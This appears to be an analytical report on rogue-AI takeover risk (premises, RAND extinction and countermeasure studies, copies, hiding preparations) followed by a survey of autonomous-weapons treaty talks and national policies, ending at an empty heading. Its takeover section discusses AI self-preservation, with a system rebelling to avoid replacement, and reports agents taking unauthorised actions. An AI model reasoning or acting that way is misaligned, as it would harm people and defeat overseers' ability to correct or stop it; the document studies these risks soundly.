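An air force whose 300 aircraft all run one flawed program can ground them and fix it, because the program has no aims apart from its owners'. The owners would lose that option against an AI system that pursued aims they never intended and that they could not switch off. Writers on the subject usually call such a system a rogue AI, and call its success a takeover. Nobody has ever fought one, so the case for worrying about it is an argument with four premises:

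- An AI system pursues aims that conflict with people's and resists attempts to stop it.
- Its copies together can outperform an organised human response.
- It can obtain means of force, because people give it weapons, or because it breaks into them, recruits human helpers or builds its own.
- People cannot isolate it, because both sides depend on the same networks, industry and territory.

The conclusion needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 24 per cent chance. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split a similar argument into six steps and gave them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than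 10 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think disaster is far more likely. These probabilities are personal judgements, but splitting the argument into steps shows where people disagree. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest.

### Conflicting aims

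Developers train a modern AI system on examples and rewards and then check how it behaves, rather than writing its aims line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system trained this way will end up with aims its developers did not intend, and that these aims may become obvious only in situations the training did not cover.

A system with unintended aims could come into conflict with people even if those aims aren't hostile. Carlsmith expects conflict because money, computing power and freedom of action help with almost any aim, and a system can't achieve its aims if people switch it off. Yudkowsky adds that the system might kill people as a side effect of using up the materials and energy they live on, or because they could build a rival to it.

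Whether an AI system would gain by rebelling depends on how much it could achieve without rebelling. Suppose it can achieve half of its aims by cooperating, all of them through a successful takeover and none if the takeover fails. Attempting a takeover is then the better choice for the system only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent. If cooperation achieved 90 per cent of its aims, the chance would have to be above 90 per cent. But if the developers were about to replace the system with a newer model, and it expected to achieve only 5 per cent of its aims by accepting that, any chance above 5 per cent would be enough.

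This reasoning shows that power would be useful to a system with long-term aims, but not that developers will build such a system. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. A program that books flights and then stops has little reason to do either. This is a good objection for narrow tools, but it weakens as companies sell agents that work for longer with less supervision.

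In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against other organisations' computer systems. The incidents do not show that the agents had lasting aims of their own, that they could have survived a determined attempt to shut them down, or that they could have gained the means to use physical force.

### Copies against an organised response

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell compares people's position with that of gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on human decisions because people are more intelligent. Russell asks how people could keep power over machines more intelligent than themselves. The comparison shows that strength is a poor defence against intelligence, but it leaves out advantages that people have over machines and gorillas never had over people. People design the machines, can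 test them before use and control their electricity supply.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, bases his argument on the number of AI systems instead. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he considers only whether AI systems could win, not whether they would attack. He assumes an AI no cleverer than a person working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the system's owner could afterwards use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

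The estimate falls to tens of millions of copies if each one needs ten times as much computing as Karnofsky assumes. The copies would also be less useful than the same number of different people, because they would share blind spots, as copies of the Go program KataGo do. At first they would all run in the buildings where the system was trained, so cutting the power there would stop every copy.

A more serious objection is that people would have AI systems on their side too. A rogue system might have to steal computing power from scattered devices, while its opponents could use whole data centres. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power helps only if AI systems take different sides. If they coordinate against people, the relevant comparison is between the total number and resources of the AIs and those of humans.

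Much therefore depends on whether other AI systems would share the fault that made one rebel. If a tenth of the world's AI capacity went rogue and the rest worked reliably for people, the defenders would have nine times as much capacity as the rogue systems. But companies train their systems in similar ways and often use one model to help build the next, so a fault in one could appear in most of them, including those monitoring the others. Machines have beaten human experts at flying and at board games, but those results are not evidence of which side other machines would take.

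### Getting hold of force

An AI system without a body could still acquire weapons. A government might put the system in charge of them, or the system might break into the computers that control them. It could also pay, deceive or threaten people into helping. Karnofsky suggests it could even make honest offers, such as promising to treat its helpers well once it was in charge. Helpers could rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see only property owned by humans. With a safe base, the system could build factories and military equipment. Other countries might hesitate to attack the base, as they now hesitate to attack many small states.

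Preparing a takeover would leave traces, because someone has to make payments, order parts and keep secrets. Suppose it needs 20 separate steps and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of attracting attention. The chance that nobody notices any of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the system reduces the risk to 1 per cent a step, its chance of staying hidden rises to about 82 per cent. A smarter adversary would choose its steps well, but it might not know what investigators were watching.

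The first AI systems to fight humans may be weak. A system that expects its developers to replace it soon cannot wait for a better opportunity, so it might try early, fail and give people a warning. Cold Takes also predicts some warning signs, but compares them with the signs before a revolution, when people can start fighting very quickly once they think they can win.

Detecting unusual behavior in an AI system helps only if someone acts on it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds in companies' safety frameworks for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also notes that models may behave differently in tests than in use.

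*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) describes a RAND exercise that tried out such a response four times. The players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in a scenario where AI also controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. According to RAND's summary, one of the main things the players needed was to establish who was behind the attack. A government that mistook a rogue system's attack for a rival state's might retaliate against that state, and the system would then face two governments fighting each other instead of one organised response.

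### Who depends on whom

People and a rogue AI system would use the same cables, power stations and factories, so neither side could wreck these without harming itself.

For now, AI's dependence on physical infrastructure favours people. Data centres need human workers to provide electricity, cooling and spare parts. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, which rely on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND study of extinction concludes that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

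Losing human support would weaken a rogue AI system slowly in some ways and quickly in others. If a tenth of its chips failed every year and it could not replace them, it would still have about 35 per cent of them after ten years, perhaps long enough to build its own factories. But a crew at a power station can cut off electricity to a data centre in minutes.

A rogue system might also keep people alive and at work until it had robots to replace them. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI would not need to hurry, because people who had lost control would probably never get it back. This is a fair reply to the claim that a system's dependence on human workers rules out extinction, but a weaker reply to the claim that this dependence would help people win, because it assumes that the system is already in control.

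The system would become harder to isolate as it spread. While it ran in one building, people could cut the power. Once it had copies on thousands of computers in many countries, no single switch would turn them all off, and shutting down the networks would also stop the payments, traffic systems and military communications that people rely on. The premise that people cannot isolate the system therefore depends mostly on their not noticing the threat until after it has spread.

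Defenders could also try to make the shared environment harder to attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an optimistic RAND paper on protecting critical infrastructure from a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. According to the post, such protection, if it worked, would also help against a state or company that used an obedient AI to seize power.

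### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, and left aside whether it would try. For each of three threats, they worked out what would have to happen for nobody to survive. Vermeer describes the work as an analysis by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, although The Sociable calls it wargaming.

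They found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are so widely spread that some would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter.

The team found pandemics harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone it reached, but an AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. They could neither rule this out nor say whether it was likely.

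The third threat was the deliberate release of industrial gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. The team concluded that enough of these gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, which might disprove the hypothesis. But it was unclear how AI would play a key role in this.

In all three cases an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail.

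This is good evidence that extinction is hard to bring about, but an AI that killed nine people in ten, or put the survivors permanently under its control, would not have caused extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human influence as separate outcomes, and the third could happen without any deaths. The study also covers only dangers that people already know about, and a smarter adversary might find others. Vermeer does not think the results justify halting AI development. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the warming gases and watching more closely for pandemics, all of which would be useful even if no AI ever rebelled.

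### Options against a rogue AI

In November 2025 RAND published a companion study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), on how to fight a rogue AI that is spreading around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer chose three responses that could have worldwide effects and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone at short notice. He then listed what would have to be true for each to work and judged how realistic those conditions were.

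| Option | Intended effect | Main doubt | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Destroy the electronics the AI runs on | Buildings shield much of the equipment | Loss of electrical power, and possible nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop copies from spreading and coordinating | The network has too many alternative routes | Harm to finance, public safety and other services |
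| Specialised AI programs | Starve the rogue AI of computing power, or hunt down and delete its copies | The programs may be too weak | People could lose control of these programs too |

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden voltages in wires. At full strength, the pulse would put about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which can destroy small components. A windowless metal-clad building would cut that to about 50 volts. One explosion gives a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake these for the start of an attack on them. The pulses would also cripple the power and communications that people would need to keep fighting, while an AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover.

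An internet shutdown would be less violent but would probably be incomplete. One method is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that turns names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another method is to withdraw the routes that the largest network companies advertise to one another, but many of those companies are outside the United States. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but it would not cut every link, because there are more than 1,000 exchanges and many private connections. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would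 still have to find and delete its copies without using the internet to organise the search.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI programs are more likely to work, though he calls them highly speculative. One kind would copy itself onto computers and use up their processing power. The other would hunt for the rogue AI and remove it, but it may lose to an unrestricted opponent if its own actions are strictly limited, and may go rogue itself if they aren't.

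Vermeer concludes that existing tools may offer no effective solution, so governments should plan with their partners in advance and put prevention first. The study shows that last-minute action by one country is a bad plan, but it doesn't rule out every response, because it deliberately omits local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. Vermeer expects that local measures would probably work better and do less damage where people can identify specific targets.

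### Whether autonomous weapons add to the danger

One view is that autonomous weapons would give a rogue AI system a ready-made force and remove the soldiers who could refuse to fight for it. Coups often fail because troops disobey. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon afterwards. A plotter with drones would only have to control the software that directs them, instead of keeping most of an army loyal. Karnofsky thinks that AI systems already operating many drones could defend a piece of territory fairly easily, or make a deal with a government in return for protection.

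The other view is that a system able to defeat humanity would not need an army's drones. It could recruit helpers, make its own weapons or take over civilian machines. Karnofsky writes on Cold Takes that the wide use of AI, including military drones, "isn't strictly necessary" for the danger. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of ordinary robots and vehicles could be "a software update away" from hostile control. It recommends robots built for specific jobs, mandatory security standards and bans on the riskiest combinations of abilities.

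Both views can be right about systems of different strength. Suppose access to autonomous weapons raises a fairly weak system's chance of a successful takeover from 1 to 10 per cent, and a very strong system's chance from 95 to 97 per cent. Keeping the weapons out of reach would prevent nine takeovers in every 100 attempts by weak systems, but only two in 100 by strong ones. So autonomous weapons matter most if the first systems to rebel are only moderately capable. If AI improves gradually, it seems more likely than not that they will be. Keeping weapons away from those systems would also give people time to learn from the failed attempts.

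A weapon's design also affects how easily a rogue system could take it over. The Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so a rogue system could not redirect drones like them in flight. It would have to change their software before launch, for example at the factory. A networked swarm is easier for its owners to recall but also easier for an intruder to take over, because both can use the same link. Armed forces could reduce this tradeoff by using a separate device for the stop command that can disarm a weapon but cannot give it a target. They could also require a person to arm each weapon by hand, which would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide but slow the launch of a large swarm.

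### Losing control without a rebellion

People could also lose control of armed forces even if every machine worked as designed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which almost everyone dies by who, if anyone, intended the killing. In one, states replace their soldiers with drones, at first under remote human command. The fleets grow to tens of millions of drones, too many for people to coordinate, so AI systems take over almost all of the command. Political leaders then show toughness by programming stricter red lines into the drones. When one side crosses a line, the other side's fleet strikes back too hard and crosses another. Reversing this is difficult in practice, and leaders who try look weak at home.

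Critch and Tsimerman class this as intentional killing by states because governments meant the drones to kill, although nobody meant them to kill everyone. In another of their scenarios, nobody intends any deaths, but machines gradually take over the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland because they earn more, and most people starve. These are stories rather than forecasts, and some of their dates look too early, such as humanoid robots being commonplace from 2027. But the military scenario could happen without any new kind of machine motive if governments kept making the same choice.

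This loss of understanding differs from a flash war because it builds up over years, before anyone fires a shot. Suppose an army updates its drones' software every week, and its one testing team needs three weeks to test an update properly. The team can test only 17 of the year's 52 updates. Two more teams would close that gap, but none of them could test how the drones would respond to the enemy's latest software, because the enemy would not share it. Each side could know its own fleet fairly well and still have little idea how the two fleets would interact.

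*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a defence ministry would have lost control if it could no longer predict whether an order to defend a border would keep the peace or start a war, even if its automated forces still obeyed. The paper relates this kind of loss to work by Kulveit and others on gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state.

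The main reason for doubt is that armed forces value obedience and predictability, so an alarming exercise could persuade them to go back to simpler systems. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the machines.

Returning to human command becomes harder with time, however. In the delegation game, a state that restrains itself alone does worse than one that delegates along with its rival. Skills also disappear, so an air force that stops training pilots and controllers for ten years cannot return to human command in a crisis, even if the law allows it. An army could measure this loss by switching off its automation for a week during an exercise and seeing whether its staff could still run the force.

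## The negotiations for a treaty on autonomous weapons

In the delegation game, a state shows restraint only if it trusts its rival to do the same. States usually promise each other such restraint by treaty. Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013, almost entirely under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they agreed to write "an instrument" by 2028, but did not agree on whether it will be legally binding.

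### How the CCW makes law

The CCW is a framework treaty with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among their subjects. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. Most supporters of new rules want a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons.

The parties decide by consensus, so in practice a formal objection from any one of the 128 parties blocks a proposal. A state could avoid a protocol's obligations by declining to join it, but blocking the protocol also stops the others from adopting rules that might later influence public opinion, arms sales and customary law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do and accept as binding.

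Consensus also has an advantage, because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW, and a protocol they accepted would cover many of the forces most likely to use these weapons. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had adopted them as standard weapons. But armies gave up little under that ban, whereas guidance that works despite jamming is already changing how Ukraine and Russia fight.

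### From 2013 to 2023

After three years of informal meetings, the parties created the GGE in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

The next attempt to go further failed at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents of a ban. The American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

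In 2023 the parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments that wanted a treaty could treat this as the first stage of drafting one, although the others could point out that they had not agreed to draft a treaty.

### What the experts agreed and what they cut

The GGE met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the discussions went on. The table compares the adopted report with earlier drafts. It draws on a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, using the chair's summary and what delegations there said had been lost.

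| Element | In the adopted report | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | A working definition based on what a weapon is capable of | – |
| Applicable law | IHL applies to these weapons | Explicit bans on weapons with unpredictable effects, and on making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully |
| Control and human judgement | Both are needed to comply with the law, with some measures to secure them | Human approval of material changes to a mission or its targets; ethical considerations |
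| Risk reduction | Legal reviews, measures against bias, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects | Reviews after a weapon is modified; predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability |
| Responsibility | Nobody can transfer accountability to a machine | Practical detail on how to apply this |

Most of these losses came in the last week. Under the December 2025 draft, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. On 3 September the chair removed the corresponding paragraph. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening duties states already had.

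That morning's draft still contained the paragraph on predictability and explainability, which the chair said was very important to many delegations. Others objected that its terms had no agreed meaning in IHL, so he added clarifications, but the paragraph was cut the next day. The objection has some merit. Engineers cannot fully explain why a neural network classifies a particular image as a tank, so a strict duty of explainability might rule out most weapons that use machine learning, and a looser duty would have needed a definition.

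Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, blames the United States and Russia. The American delegation said the Group had not had enough time to agree on topics such as the review of modified weapons. Lack of time is a weak explanation for why the rolling text no longer includes predictability and reliability, which, according to Brazil, were in every earlier version.

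The chair dates the agreement to Friday 4 September, but AFP, in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), dates it to Saturday, when the Dutch foreign minister announced it. On Friday evening the chair had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run late without changing its official date, so the formal date is Friday even if the delegates finished later.

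The report creates no new legal obligations. Turkey stated for the record that the word "must" in the text only reflects duties that each state already has. Turkey also opposes using the GGE's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

### The two-tier proposal

Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and limit. The second would allow other autonomous weapons but limit, for example, their targets, the area they search and how long they operate.

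Under the ICRC's version, states could not use a drone that changed its behaviour during a mission in ways its operators could not foresee, or build a quadcopter that searched for anyone in an enemy uniform. A Phalanx gun firing at missiles and a Harpy hunting military radars would fall into the second tier.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would add little to existing law, which already prohibits attacks whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the law requires. It would mainly make that rule easier to apply to software. The ban on targeting people would be new, because enemy soldiers are normally lawful targets. The ICRC defends this ban by arguing that in almost any realistic combat it can imagine, such weapons would be likely to attack wounded or surrendering soldiers, or civilians. It also warns that police forces, criminals and terrorists could acquire the weapons.

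Critics can reply that the ban is arbitrary, since a machine could still kill soldiers inside a tank. The ICRC's answer depends partly on software currently being bad at recognising surrender, so it would weaken if the software improved. The concern about police and criminals would remain, because a drone that recognised people more reliably would be more useful to them too.

Delegations disagree about whether the adopted report keeps the two-tier approach. France and Spain said it does, while Cuba listed the approach among the losses. The report separates prohibitions from regulations, but the ICRC says it restates general rules of IHL without turning them into specific guidance for developers and users. The report contains neither of the two bans the ICRC wants. The ICRC also regretted that, by July, the draft no longer limited these weapons to targets that are military by nature.

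### Speed, escalation and loss of control

The December 2025 draft, which was more detailed than the adopted report, did not mention machine speed or escalation. Its closest provisions were limits on each weapon's operation and measures to reduce "unintended engagements", such as training and clear displays.

None of these measures covers how two sides' weapons react to each other, which is what causes a flash war. IHL regulates how people fight once an armed conflict exists, so even full compliance would do little to stop a war from starting by accident.

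Self-defence makes this gap harder to close. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said on the last day of the GGE that it understood one clause to permit autonomous functions for self-protection within a mission a person had already authorised. Automatic return fire is one such function, and it drives the escalation in the earlier example of two navies in a strait.

The drafts also assume that every weapon has an owner who remains in charge of it. They place duties on states and people, not machines, which is sensible in law but does not address an AI system that nobody commands. The December draft came closest to doing so with its safeguard against weapons changing their own missions, but Norway and France both listed this subject among those missing from the final report.

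### What governments said they wanted

At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion and said that moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

The United States avoided saying whether the next mandate should be to negotiate. It asked for several more years, more meetings each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to these weapons. More time would help with difficult technical questions but would also let armed forces deploy more of these weapons before any rules existed.

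China made the shortest statement of the major powers. It supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a next mandate that everyone could accept, a position that committed it to very little. India wanted further deliberation, opposed stigmatizing new technology and warned against parallel sets of rules. Israel stressed that the report did not prejudge the legal nature of its elements and offered to continue the discussion.

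Britain and France took positions between these states and the supporters of a treaty. Britain wanted a mandate that could "command broad support" and keep the consensus intact. France said the mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that it would work towards one everyone could accept. Ukraine, which has more experience of drone warfare than almost any other state, did not speak in this debate.

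Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama later proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Several of them had already said in September that another round of discussion would be pointless. Brazil called a simple extension of the GGE's mandate unacceptable. Panama suggested that if the parties did renew it, the GGE should meet for no more than five days. The ICRC's delegate made the same point, saying in a dozen different ways that the mandate was finished.

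Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. These included 66 CCW parties, just over half of all parties to the CCW. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* cites Reuters as reporting that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time by November. Neither number was enough, because the talks required consensus.

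### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining that followed. The table shows how the proposed task changed.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
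| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
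| By 3.30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Before the final dispute, supporters of a treaty had already made their largest concession by accepting "instrument" in place of "protocol", which meant that negotiations could end in a political declaration. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Løvold repeats hearsay among delegates that the Russian team had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If true, this would explain why it objected to "negotiate" even though the word no longer implied a treaty.

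Two news reports describe the same decision differently. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, the Associated Press wrote that efforts to set firm rules "ran aground". The Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, reported that countries had agreed to begin developing an international pact. "Develop" is probably a translation of the word that appears in English as "elaborate". Neither report describes a commitment to a binding treaty.

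It is less clear which states were responsible for the result. RTS reported that the United States and Russia both opposed a binding agreement, and Reuters also named Israel. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, said only that "some delegations" had objected to the word "negotiate". Løvold blames the United States and Russia equally in his headline, but in his account of the last hours he names only Russia as refusing the text. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Russia blocked the final wording, but it is unknown whether the United States would have blocked it alone.

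The decision gives the experts two years to write the instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News. This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. But the experts must agree on a text by consensus, and the parties must then adopt any protocol by consensus, so an opponent can stop it at either stage. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

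### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no state can block it alone. In November 2025 its First Committee, where all the UN's members consider disarmament, voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons. 156 states voted in favour, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against. In October 2026, according to the ICRC, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

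Support rose slightly, having already included more than four fifths of the UN's 193 members. But these resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote in New York for negotiations without accepting any particular rule at the talks in Geneva.

The United States supported a UN resolution on military uses of AI in 2024. In 2025 it voted against a similar one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports. The American delegation described the resolution as a step towards global governance that it did not want. The resolution provided only for a three-day meeting and a summary of the discussion, so the delegation was objecting to starting a process at all.

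### A treaty without the main military powers

States that want binding rules could negotiate them outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW parties agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, and they finished the Mine Ban Convention in 1997. Norway led a similar effort that produced a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008. States could also use the General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the conference that negotiated it.

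Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. CCW states have so far adopted protocols by consensus, however, so opponents who could not prevent the conference could still block the protocol.

Løvold thinks serious supporters of a treaty must now leave the CCW. Singapore replied to such proposals in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using autonomous weapons stayed out. South Africa wants negotiations but also warned against moving them, because separate forums could deepen divisions. There may therefore be no majority for leaving the CCW, even though there is one for a treaty.

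The Mine Ban Convention is the best test of what a treaty can do when the main military powers have not joined it. Its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The United States never joined, but it used almost no anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War. Public disapproval may have influenced that, although the United States also fought few wars in which such mines would have helped much.

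The Mine Ban Convention did much less where countries felt threatened. Russia, which is not a member, has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the convention.

Autonomous weapons seem harder to restrain in this way, because armed forces expect more from them than from mines. The United States, China, Russia and India also account for more than half of the world's military spending. If all four stayed out, a treaty would barely change the incentives in their rivalries. It could even put a member at a disadvantage, like the state in the delegation game that restrains itself alone. Governments near Russia would consider this risk before signing.

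A narrower treaty, covering only small drones that hunt people, might do more. Few governments need these drones, so many could give them up without losing much. If members also refused to make, finance or transfer them, armed groups would find it harder to buy them in bulk. This would help with the danger that worries Russell most, the mass production of cheap anti-personnel weapons. But the cameras, motors and computers inside the drones are civilian goods, so the treaty would hinder large factories more than small workshops.

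A separate treaty could also make agreement within the CCW less likely. After the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, the United States and other large producers supported a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only some of these weapons. In 2011 about 50 states, many of them members of the stricter treaty, rejected the protocol because they feared it would make the remaining cluster munitions look acceptable, and the large producers faced no new limits. Supporters of a strict ban on autonomous weapons could face the same choice in 2028 if the experts produce weak rules that Russia and the United States would accept.

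## National rules and agreements between rivals

The Geneva experts have until 2028 to write an instrument, which may not be binding. In the meantime, a government can restrict its own forces or make arrangements with a particular rival, and a company can restrict how customers use its software. These limits can take effect much sooner than a treaty, but they are easier to drop. Most aim to stop a weapon from attacking the wrong target, and they do less to stop two sides' weapons from triggering responses from each other.

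### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 sets rules for how the US armed forces design, test and approve autonomous weapons, but does not ban them. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. Testers must check that it works against an enemy who adapts and takes realistic countermeasures. If its software later changes, including through machine learning, they must test it again.

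Most new autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews, one before development and one before the forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

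Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, as are autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. A supervised weapon is exempt if it defends a crewed ship or a base against sudden or overwhelming attack, as Phalanx does. The 2023 version added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, provided that the weapons attack only objects.

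In the earlier example of two navies in a strait, this last exemption could cover a drone that fires back at other drones to protect an uncrewed vessel. Automatic return fire drives a flash war, and supervision adds little protection when shots come five seconds apart. The drone would still need testing and a legal review, but it would not need review by the senior officials who might ask how a rival's software would respond.

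The Directive is also a department policy and not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

### What China and Britain say they will not build

In 2018 China told the GGE that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its 2022 working paper divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. A weapon seems to need all five features to count as unacceptable, so a swarm with a stop command would be acceptable even if no one could send the command in time. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, so the promise restricts China little.

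Britain's 2022 policy on military AI is broader. It rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and the government says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. A stop button alone might not satisfy this policy. But humans can be involved by setting limits before launch, and the government decides how much involvement is needed. The House of Lords committee that heard Russell's evidence urged the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether the government is keeping its promise.

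Neither country limits how quickly a permitted weapon may answer an attack, or how heavily.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

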